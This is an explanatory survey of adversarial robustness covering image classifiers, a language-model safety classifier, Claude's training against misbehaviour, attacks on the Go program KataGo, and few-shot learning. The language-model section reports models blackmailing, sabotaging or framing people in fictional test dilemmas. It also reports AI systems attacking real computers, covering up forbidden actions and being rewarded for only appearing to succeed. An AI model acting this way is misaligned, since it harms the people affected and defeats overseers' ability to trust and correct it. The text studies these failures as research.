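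In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) also raised accuracy on ImageNet. Many image networks rescale their internal signals using averages computed over a batch of pictures. Attacked pictures produce different averages from ordinary ones, and the team argued that mixing the two was a large part of why adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary ones. Their method, AdvProp, therefore keeps separate averages for each kind of picture during training and uses only the averages for ordinary pictures afterwards. It raised the accuracy of a network called EfficientNet-B7 by 0.7 points on ImageNet and by 7 points on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs selected because an earlier classifier had got them wrong. AdvProp uses attacks as extra training data and is not meant to make a network withstand a determined attacker.

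In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) used 204 ImageNet models to test whether these gains mean that resisting attacks prepares a network for natural changes in general. Their tests included new photographs collected by the same procedure as ImageNet's, pictures of household objects from odd angles, and frames from videos. More accurate models tend to do better on all such tests, so the team compared each model's result with the one predicted from its ordinary ImageNet accuracy. A model has "effective robustness" only if it beats that prediction.

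By this measure, robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, carried over little or not at all to the natural shifts. Some of AdvProp's gain on difficult photographs may also come from producing a better classifier overall. Taori and colleagues found that training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and it still left most of the gap.

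Later work narrowed the gap much further in the same way. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained a model called CLIP on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet. Without any training on ImageNet's labelled examples, CLIP reduced the gap in accuracy between ImageNet and the shifted tests by up to 75%. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) then varied the possible causes one at a time in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*. They found that the improvement came mainly from the variety of the training pictures, and that the text contributed little. More varied data is therefore much more likely than adversarial training to help a developer worried about new cameras and unfamiliar scenes.

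### Language models trained on their own misbehaviour

An attacker can rewrite a whole passage of text, and there is no obvious equivalent of a limit of 8/255. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at the nonprofit Redwood Research used a language model to continue short pieces of fiction and trained a classifier to reject any continuation in which somebody got hurt. Contractors looked for violent passages that the classifier would accept, some with the help of software that suggested changes. The team added these passages to the classifier's training data.

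After this training, the average time contractors needed to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the software and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The classifier did no worse on ordinary text. But the contractors still found failures by searching in much the same ways as before. In a later assessment, Ziegler wrote that the project had fallen well short of its goal of a system that never visibly failed. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on randomly sampled text, and some glaring failures remained. Ziegler thought poor choices in the training process could explain this, so the project did not show that the approach was hopeless.

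Newer language models act as agents, which gives them more ways to misbehave. The AI company Anthropic tested its Claude models in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to train the model not to misbehave.

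They began with about 10,000 made-up cases that closely resembled the tests, and kept only answers in which the model resisted the temptation to misbehave. Fine-tuning on these lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new answers to such cases using extra instructions, which they removed before training. In these answers, the model more often discussed its values and explained why it was refusing. The best version lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

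Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of a very different kind of data worked as well as about 85 million tokens of test-like cases. In this data, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the model gives a considered answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The model itself has no goal to protect and nothing to sabotage in these conversations.

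The difference was larger outside the tests. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit for many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour there, whereas the model trained on ethical advice had the best overall score. Anthropic's products showed a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like cases, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such cases. The two models differ in other ways too, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence. Training on test-like cases also makes the test less useful, because a low score is no longer strong evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

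The advice worked well partly because of its quality. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the model misbehaved in 19% of cases, nearly as often as with no extra training. Choosing a broader topic was therefore not enough, and the answers also had to contain good reasoning, as they did in the test-like cases.

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude misbehaved because its earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools and took no actions. They suggest that in an unfamiliar situation, the model falls back on what it learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Two of their experiments support this. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. When they trained a model on documents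 about the constitution together with stories of AIs behaving well, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

Scores on the dilemmas improved somewhat faster when the team added descriptions of tools to the chats used in safety training, even though the chats gave the model no reason to use them. The benefits of the documents also lasted through later rounds of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

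In a related experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about their intended values before any training on how to behave. Two models trained on the same examples of good behaviour could end up with different values, depending on how the documents they had read explained those examples.

Training aimed at tests sometimes carries over to new ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, one at a time, by training models to do better on public benchmarks. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents worked with several benchmarks for each problem, which probably made it harder to succeed by exploiting the quirks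 of a single test. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) lists three for privacy violations. These results are compatible with the audit of Sonnet 4, because the new tests measured the same kind of misbehaviour as the training, while the audit covered many kinds.

In December 2026, Anthropic researcher Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

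Some of the remaining misbehaviour may come from the rest of a model's training. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that when results are hard to check, reinforcement learning can reward a model for appearing to succeed, and that character training has not overcome this in practice. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their advice, documents or stories to stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating.

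## A Go program retrained after each defeat

Training on known attacks gave image classifiers and language models only narrow protection. It has also given only narrow protection in the board game Go, which looks like an easier case because the best programs already play far better than people. Since 2022, researchers and the developers of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, have repeatedly tried to remove one well-understood weakness through training. The old attacks mostly stopped working, but researchers kept finding new ones, usually with a small fraction of the computation used to train the defended program.

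### Why Go should be easier to defend

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures it by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) gives several reasons to expect a robust Go program. Go programs are already superhuman in average play. On each turn, an attacker can only pass or place a stone on one of at most 361 points, whereas the attacker of a small photograph can adjust 3,072 numbers at once. Go is also a contest by nature, so playing well against ordinary opponents doesn't in principle conflict with playing well against malicious ones, whereas clean and robust accuracy may conflict for images. The rules also determine who won, so Go has no equivalent of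 the attacked photographs that no longer fit their labels.

Even the best human players now need a head start against KataGo. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one in July 2026, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. But Shin started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He also had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move.

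### How KataGo learns and plays

KataGo's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A search uses these outputs to explore how the game might continue, adding one position at a time to a tree. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that a version from December 2023 is already superhuman at 64 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

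KataGo learned mainly through self-play, meaning that it played games against itself. Training then adjusted the network's weights so that its preferred moves matched those found by search and its predicted results matched the actual ones. This resembles adversarial training, since the opponent improves along with the player. Idealised versions of self-play provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training falls well short of that ideal.

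### The cyclic attack

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program purely to beat KataGo. The attacker started with random weights, played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it ran KataGo's network to predict the replies, but it had no access to KataGo's weights. The team began with weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

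The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. The team added a fixed rule that blocked this trick, then trained another attacker, which discovered the cyclic attack:

1. The attacker builds a group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones.
2. The attacker surrounds the ring from the outside.
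3. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the group inside it, but it plays elsewhere.
4. The attacker captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of such a game, and often falls only one move before it loses the ring. The attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games when it used 10 million. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo; Tseng and colleagues later estimated 10%.

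The attacker loses to amateurs but beats the Go program by exploiting a specific blind spot. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Amateurs can easily learn to recognise the ring and capture the group inside it in time, so it is surprising that training a superhuman program to do the same is so hard.

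### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the attacker, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring of stones.

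Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. They wanted a program that avoided game-losing blunders a person would not make and that took a lot of computation to beat reliably. The table shows their new attackers' results. Visits refer to the defender's search, and the last column includes the training of any earlier attacker that the new one started from.

| Defended program | Old attacker's win rate | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation as a share of the defender's |
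|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Original cyclic attacker: 0% | "Gift" attacker: 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Original cyclic attacker: 0% | Cyclic attacker: 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Gift: 0% at 512 visits; December's cyclic attacker: 3% at 4,096 | Cyclic attacker with a larger ring: 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Program after nine rounds of attack and defence | Eighth attacker: about 3% at 300 visits | Ninth attacker: 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
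| Program after nine rounds of attack and defence | Eighth attacker: about 3% at 300 visits | Separately trained attacker: 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Original cyclic attacker: 2.5% at 512 visits | Fine-tuned cyclic attacker: 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

The first defence came from KataGo's own developers, who added hand-made cyclic positions to the starting positions for self-play. They added more as online players found them, until cyclic positions made up a few tenths of a percent of the total. The December 2023 version had received about three times as much of this training as the May 2023 version.

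In the gift attack, which does not involve a ring, KataGo makes a pointless move that lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo then needs to take one back, but recapturing would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, so a group of the attacker's that had seemed lost survives. KataGo had trained with this rule, and one of its inputs marks the forbidden moves. But the rule rarely changes the best move in an ordinary game, so training may have done little to teach the network when it matters. The attack works much less well when KataGo searches with more than about 1,000 visits, because the mistake becomes visible after a few moves.

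In February 2024, the developers added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to the training data, and both attacks almost stopped working. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned an older cyclic attacker against the May 2024 version. The new attack used a larger, elongated ring, and the team's Go expert could copy it without computer help. The expert beat the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

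In the second defence, iterated adversarial training, the team trained the defender and the attacker in turn for nine rounds. They started with the undefended 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. The team then froze the defender and fine-tuned the attacker against it.

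Every defender soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the attacker it trained on, and usually beat all the earlier attackers too. But the attackers kept finding new versions of the ring. One built a very large group inside it, while others used small groups or shapes that allowed repeated captures. A person would see these as minor variations that call for the same reply.

The ninth attacker was trained after the last round of defence, so no defender had trained against it. Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers that had never played any of the intermediate defenders. One started from an early, non-cyclic version of the original attacker and still learned a cyclic attack. The other won 91% of games when the defender used 512 visits but only 5% when it used 4,096. These attackers used 600 visits, slightly more than the defender's 512, but extra search was not the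 main reason they won. With only 64 visits, they and the gift attacker still won between 55% and 91% of games.

This defence also weakened the program's ordinary play somewhat. The undefended 2022 version won 66% of games against the final, nine-round defender when both used 4,096 visits. The defender was still clearly superhuman, but an ideal player would not have to give up ordinary strength to defend itself.

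KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, layer by layer. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, one that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore built a Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained it from scratch through self-play. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals at 65,536 visits.

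The original cyclic attacker occasionally beat this program without any further training, and a fine-tuned version won most of its games. The 467% in the table looks unusually high because the transformer had received so little training. Fine-tuning alone still took about 73% as much computation as training the transformer, which is a lot relative to the target, but the attack shows that changing the network did not remove the weakness.

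The team also tested the transformer on a ring on an 11-by-11 board. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When the team changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, correctly favoring Black. Since the board was small and the rest of the position was unchanged, the ring itself seems to have caused the error.

### Why the weakness kept coming back

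Tseng and colleagues conclude that the defended programs learned to handle particular versions of the cyclic attack but not the general principle. People see these versions as one kind of ring with one remedy, but the programs' knowledge did not carry over smoothly from one to the next. There are many versions because the size of the ring, the group inside it and the stones outside it can all vary. The ninth attacker also won 36% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits, although it had never trained against that program, so the two defences had left some of the same gaps.

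Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause. A program that plays only against itself meets an opponent with the same strength and blind spots. If neither side knows how to attack a ring, the games contain few examples that would correct the mistake. They did not test this explanation directly, but arrived at it partly because the results with the transformer had ruled out convolutional networks as the sole cause.

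Other experiments suggest that the weakness can arise without self-play. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. They tested both against the original cyclic attacker in 720 games, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70.44% of the games. A lack of instructive rings in the training games could explain the failures in both studies.

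The other network alternated between convolutional and transformer layers and lost only 23.91% of its games, so network design does seem to matter, even if a pure transformer was not enough. However, Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against their network, which is the test that the other defences failed. Their result is comparable to the old attacker's win rates in the table.

### Whether more training could be enough

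Each attack became much less effective once the defender had trained on it. Over the nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics chip), compared with 5,114 for the attackers. More search also helped, and the two separately trained attackers stopped improving before they could win many games at 4,096 visits.

But an attacker's lack of progress is weak evidence of safety. The original attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked even against deep search. The ninth attacker could still beat the nine-round defender at 65,536 visits. The defended programs needed more extra search to start winning against the strongest attackers than to beat a copy of themselves.

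Wang and colleagues had suggested that with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo might take too much computation to be practical. They had needed more computation to raise the attacker's win rate against the patched program than against the original. But the computation needed did not rise as expected over the next year of KataGo's training. The May 2024 version had received 4.7 times as much adversarial training as the May 2023 version, yet Tseng and colleagues beat it more often at the same search budget, after 293 GPU-days of fine-tuning compared with 1,155 for the May 2023 version. Their attacker had a head start because it was fine-tuned from the one that had beaten the 2023 version.

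That does not refute the suggestion, since cyclic positions were still a tiny part of KataGo's training. KataGo has continued to train since May 2024, so the win rates in the table may not apply to current versions. In May 2026, its developers added experimental support for training transformers, according to the release notes *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026).

Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might still produce a fully robust Go program. They recommend looking for ways to discover varied attacks with less computation, since finding attacks took about 18 times as much as training the defenders. They also suggest training against a population of different opponents, which would address the lack of variety in self-play, and updating the program while attackers are still learning to beat it, instead of leaving its weights fixed between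 rounds of training.

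## Recognising a new class of image from a few examples

The best-known methods for recognising a new class from one to five labelled pictures date from 2016 and 2017, and they worked well on small benchmarks. Most of their success came from visual features the network had already learned, so they did worse when the new classes looked unlike those used in training. They also had no resistance to the small pixel changes that fool ordinary classifiers.

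### People and the Omniglot characters

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) compared people with computer models at learning new handwritten characters. The characters came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. In the main test, a person sees one image of an unfamiliar character and has to find the same character among 20 drawings from the same alphabet, so random guesses would be wrong 95% of the time.

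According to the team's progress report, *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), people made errors in at most 4.5% of trials, and might have done better if they had answered more slowly or been rewarded for accuracy. The team's model, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), had an error rate of 3.3%. It treats a character as a short program for drawing it with pen strokes, and searches for a program that explains the image. It had learned which strokes are common from 964 characters in 30 other alphabets, and from recordings of people drawing them. A plain convolutional network trained on the same characters had an error rate of 13.5%.

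Newer networks soon had much lower error rates, partly because researchers had made the test easier. They had started mixing characters from different alphabets, which are easier to tell apart, and had created extra training classes by rotating the characters. Lake and colleagues retrained one of the best new methods, the prototypical network, for the original test. Its error rate was 13.7%, compared with 4.0% on the easier version. With only five alphabets to learn from, which is closer to most people's experience, its error rate was about 30%, compared with about 4% for BPL.

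At least one network has beaten people on the original test. *Local Contrast Learning* (2018) reports 98.92% accuracy after training on the 964 characters. But a person who has seen a character once can also copy it, break it into strokes and invent others in the same style. BPL could do all of this. Judges who tried to tell its copies from human ones were right only 52% of the time. As of 2019, no other model had attempted the full set of tasks.

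People also did better than models in a one-shot test of object recognition. *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?* gave models and human volunteers the same experiment, with 36 tests of how far the learning carried over. The best 1% of models behaved fairly similarly to people, but models generalised more weakly, and every model differed from people by more than chance.

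### Training on many small tasks

If a developer simply trains a large network on five pictures, it will memorise them. Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, argued that training should instead look like the eventual test. They trained a network on a long series of small tasks called episodes:

1. Pick N classes at random from the training data.
2. Take K labelled pictures of each class. These form the support set.
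3. Take other pictures of the same classes. These form the query set.
4. Have the network label the query pictures with the help of the support set.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the errors on the query pictures.

In an N-way K-shot task, the classes change from one episode to the next, so the network can't succeed by memorising what a particular class looks like. It has to learn how to use a support set of labelled examples, which makes this a form of meta-learning. Researchers test the network on classes that appeared in no training episode. In a 5-way test, random guessing gives 20% accuracy.

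A matching network compares the query picture with every support picture and gives the labels of the most similar ones the most weight. Vinyals and colleagues removed 118 randomly chosen classes from ImageNet, trained on the rest and ran 5-way 1-shot tests on the removed classes. The matching network was right 93.2% of the time, compared with 87.6% for matching pictures by the features of an ordinary classifier.

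The advantage disappeared when the 118 missing classes were all dogs. The matching network then scored 58.8% and the ordinary features 59.8%. Vinyals and colleagues explained that random training episodes mostly contain very different things, whereas the test required telling similar breeds apart. Episodic training therefore has its own training distribution, made up of tasks, and they warned that the method would stop working for tasks far outside it.

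### Prototypical networks

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, simplified the comparison. Their network turns each picture into a list of numbers, its features, which can be treated as a point in space. The prototype of a class is the average of its support points:

cₖ = (1/K) × (sum of f(x) over the K support pictures of class k)

Here f(x) stands for the features of picture x. The probability that a query picture belongs to class k depends on d, the squared distance from its features to each prototype:

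p(k) = exp(−d(f(x), cₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(f(x), cⱼ))

Suppose that there are only two features and two classes. Class A has support points (1, 0) and (3, 0), so its prototype is (2, 0). Class B has (0, 4) and (0, 2), so its prototype is (0, 3). A query picture lands at (2, 1). Its squared distance is 0² + 1² = 1 from A's prototype and 2² + 2² = 8 from B's. The probability of A is

e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻⁸) ≈ 0.999

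During training, the loss for this picture is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. The loss would be about 0.001 if the picture belonged to A and about 7 if it belonged to B. In the second case, the algorithm would adjust the weights to move the picture closer to B's prototype.

With squared distances, the boundary between two classes is always straight. In this example it is the line 4x − 6y + 5 = 0, where x and y are the two features. The support pictures only fix the position of such boundaries. The function f, which the network learned earlier from other classes, alone determines which pictures lie close together. Real networks use more features, 64 for Omniglot and 1,600 for the larger photographs in mini-ImageNet.

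Mini-ImageNet, the standard few-shot benchmark, has 600 pictures for each of 100 ImageNet classes. The usual split uses 64 classes for training, 16 for choosing settings and 20 for testing. On test tasks with five classes, the prototypical network reached 49.4% accuracy with one example per class and 68.2% with five. Snell and colleagues got these results by training on harder tasks, with 20 or 30 classes in each episode. They suggest that this forces the network to make finer distinctions.

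### MAML

Model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, changes the network's weights for each new task. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, looked for starting weights from which a few steps of ordinary training would be enough. For each task i, an inner update starts from the shared weights θ and takes a step that lowers the loss on the support set:

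θᵢ′ = θ − α ∇L(θ; support set of task i)

An outer update then changes the starting weights according to how well the adapted weights do on the query sets:

θ ← θ − β ∇ Σᵢ L(θᵢ′; query set of task i)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, and α and β are the step sizes. The outer update changes θ to reduce the loss after adaptation, so it can produce a very different θ than training on all the tasks together would.

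In a simple example, a model has a single weight θ and two tasks, with losses 5θ² and (θ − 6)². Ordinary joint training would settle at θ = 1, where the sum of the losses is lowest. From there, one inner step with α = 0.1 reduces the first loss to 0 but leaves the second at 16. Because one step solves the first task from any starting point, MAML can optimise θ for the second task alone, which gives θ = 6. The first loss is 180 there before adaptation, but both losses are 0 afterwards.

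Finn and colleagues showed a similar effect with sine waves of varying height and position. After MAML training, a network could fit a new wave from five points and continue the curve into a region where it had no points. A network trained on all the waves together could not, because different waves required different outputs for the same input. On mini-ImageNet, MAML reached 48.7% accuracy with one example per class and 63.1% with five. MAML can also train programs that play games or control robots, where a method based on comparing pictures is of little use.

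### Reused features or rapid learning

MAML's name and design suggest that the network learns something substantial from the support set. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, tested this by preventing parts of a trained MAML network from adapting. The final layer, or head, has to change because its first output might mean "dog" in one task and "aeroplane" in the next, but it was unclear whether the earlier layers, which compute the features, change in any useful way. The table gives 5-way accuracy on mini-ImageNet in percent.

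| What adapts to the new task | 1 example per class | 5 examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| All layers (MAML) | 46.9 | 63.1 |
| Only the head, in testing | 46.3 | 61.0 |
| Only the head, in training and testing | 46.7 | 61.5 |
| No layers; the network compares features | 48.0 | 62.2 |

Freezing all the feature layers lowered accuracy by at most about two points. Raghu and colleagues also measured how similar each layer's signals were before and after adaptation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The feature layers scored above 0.9 and the head below 0.5. The same pattern was already present a third of the way through training. They concluded that MAML works mainly by reusing features, and that its starting weights are effective because they contain good features.

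The features still have to come from suitable training. When the team compared pictures using an untrained network's features, accuracy with five examples was 43.2%. Training the network as an ordinary classifier raised accuracy to 54.4%, well below the 61.5% from MAML's features. Training on episodes therefore seemed to help, mostly by shaping the features in advance.

All these tests drew the new classes from the same dataset as the old ones, where existing features are most likely to fit. *Meta-ticket* (2022) cites BOIL, a later variant of MAML that adapts the feature layers and keeps the head fixed. BOIL did better than both MAML and the head-only version when the test data came from a different dataset. Feature reuse may therefore accurately describe what MAML does on the standard benchmarks but not be the best strategy for unfamiliar data.

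### New classes from a different domain

In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (2019), Chen, Wang and colleagues reimplemented several few-shot methods under the same conditions and compared them with a simple baseline. The baseline trains an ordinary classifier on the old classes, freezes its features and trains a new final layer on the support set. A variant scores each class by the angle between that class's weights and the picture's features.

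The experiments used mini-ImageNet and CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. For the last column of the table, the methods were trained on mini-ImageNet's general objects and tested on CUB's birds. The figures are 5-way accuracy in percent with five examples per class. The first two columns used a four-layer network and the last used an 18-layer one, so only comparisons within a column are fair.

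| Method | Mini-ImageNet only | Birds only | From mini-ImageNet to birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.5 | 64.2 | 65.6 |
| Baseline using angles | 66.4 | 79.3 | 62.0 |
| Matching network | 63.5 | 75.3 | 53.1 |
| Prototypical network | 64.2 | 76.4 | 62.0 |
| MAML | 62.7 | 75.8 | 51.3 |

On the two single-dataset tests, the angle-based baseline matched or beat the meta-learning methods in the table. When the domain changed, the plain baseline came first, 14 points ahead of MAML. Earlier papers had also underestimated the baseline. Adding cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the training pictures, a standard practice, raised its mini-ImageNet result from 54.5% to 62.5%. That underestimate may explain some of episodic training's apparent advantage over ordinary training.

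Chen and colleagues traced the meta-learners' poor results on birds to a lack of adaptation. The baseline trains its new final layer for 100 steps, whereas MAML takes only a few steps and a matching network takes none. Both improved considerably when the team adapted MAML for 100 steps and gave the matching network a newly trained final layer. Such adaptation could harm a prototypical network when the new classes resembled the old ones.

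This is compatible with the finding on feature reuse, because the baseline does not change its features either. The old features evidently contained useful information about birds, but a routine learned from episodes of general objects did not make good use of it.

### Large pretrained models

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* that training and adaptation methods can be chosen completely independently of each other. Developers can therefore take the best features available, regardless of who trained them or how, and choose an adaptation method afterwards. By 2025 and 2026, developers usually started with a very large pretrained model and either added a small new classifier on top or, if it was a language model that accepts images, put example images in the prompt.

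Some of these models need no example pictures. CLIP, the model trained on captioned internet pictures, converts pictures and sentences into points in the same space, so the point for "a photo of a heron" can serve as a prototype for herons. Snell and colleagues tried this on a small scale in 2017, using descriptions of bird species in place of support pictures. CLIP's developers found that, on average, class names worked about as well as a new classifier trained on CLIP's features with four labelled pictures per class.

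But the classes in such a test are rarely new to the model. CLIP's 400 million training images from the internet probably include most of the bird species in CUB, so a high score mostly reflects earlier training. CLIP did much worse on images that are rare online. It classified only 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly when given just the class names, and a simple classifier trained on the raw pixels did better.

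### Few-shot learners under attack

Adversarial training becomes relevant to few-shot learning when an attacker can alter the images that a few-shot classifier has to label. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning* (2020), Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein attacked several such classifiers with 20 steps of projected gradient descent, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, the same method and limit used against the CIFAR-10 classifiers. With five examples per class on mini-ImageNet, prototypical networks and two newer methods labelled 70% to 78% of unaltered images correctly, but 0% of attacked images.

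As a remedy, the team adversarially trained the feature layers on all the old classes together, then fitted a new final layer to each support set. Robust accuracy was between 18% and 25%, depending on the few-shot method. This is hardly any protection, because giving every picture the same label would score 20% on a 5-way task, with or without an attack.

Their own method, adversarial querying, puts the attack inside the episodes:

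1. Draw a support set and a query set.
2. Adapt the network to the unaltered support set.
3. Alter the query pictures to make the adapted network fail.
4. Change the starting weights to lower the loss on the altered query pictures.

In mathematical terms, this is the min-max problem of ordinary adversarial training with an adaptation step added:

min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(A(θ, S), x + δ, y) ]

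A(θ, S) stands for the weights after adaptation to the support set S, and x + δ is the altered query picture, whose correct label is y. The network is therefore trained to resist attacks on classes it has just learned. The table shows the percentage of mini-ImageNet pictures that R2-D2, a few-shot method, classified correctly with five examples per class. This method keeps its features fixed and computes a new final layer directly.

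| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary episodes | 73.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarially trained features | 39.1 | 25.3 |
| Adversarial querying | 57.9 | 31.5 |

Adversarial querying was better on both measures than transferring robust features, but it lowered clean accuracy by 15 points, and its robust accuracy of 31.5% is still not far above 20%. With one example per class, robust accuracy was 20.6%. The simple Omniglot characters were much easier to protect, and on 5-shot tasks with them the method raised MAML's robust accuracy from 82.3% to 95.9% with no loss of clean accuracy.

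Goldblum and colleagues also tried adding adversarial training only at the point of adaptation, which would have avoided the compute-heavy episodes. This raised MAML's robust accuracy on 5-shot mini-ImageNet from 0.03% to 1.55%. Attacking the support pictures as well as the query pictures during training did not help, but adapting only the final layer raised MAML's robust accuracy from 23.1% to 25.2% and its clean accuracy from 33.5% to 40.1%. A few labelled pictures seem to be enough for a model to choose among robust features it already has, but not to learn new ones.

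In 2024, Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning via Parameter Co-distillation*, combined two kinds of adversarial training. One copy of the network learns from episodes, as in adversarial querying, and another learns to classify all the training classes at once. After each training step, a third network moves its weights slightly towards the average of the other two:

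θ ← 0.99 θ + 0.01 × (θ₁ + θ₂)/2

Later in training, the algorithm regularly copies the combined weights back to both learners so they don't drift apart. It also starts both learners' attacks from a shared pattern for each class, and slows down whichever learner is more robust. The next table compares the result with adversarial querying and a method Dong published with other colleagues in 2022. All three use a 12-layer network on mini-ImageNet, and the robust figures come from AutoAttack, the stronger set of attacks used for the CIFAR-10 records.

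| Method | 1 example, clean | 1 example, robust | 5 examples, clean | 5 examples, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial querying | 41.9 | 17.8 | 64.5 | 25.7 |
| 2022 method | 45.8 | 32.6 | 64.6 | 47.6 |
| 2024 method | 50.3 | 33.7 | 68.8 | 50.5 |

Robust accuracy with five examples was almost twice that of adversarial querying, but the 2022 method, which learns all the classes at once, had already achieved most of that gain. This complicates the 2020 result, in which training on episodes clearly beat training on all classes at once. When Dong and colleagues tested a larger network on another dataset, training on episodes alone gave better clean accuracy, while training on all classes gave better robust accuracy. Combining the two improved both kinds of accuracy, even compared with single networks that had more weights in total.

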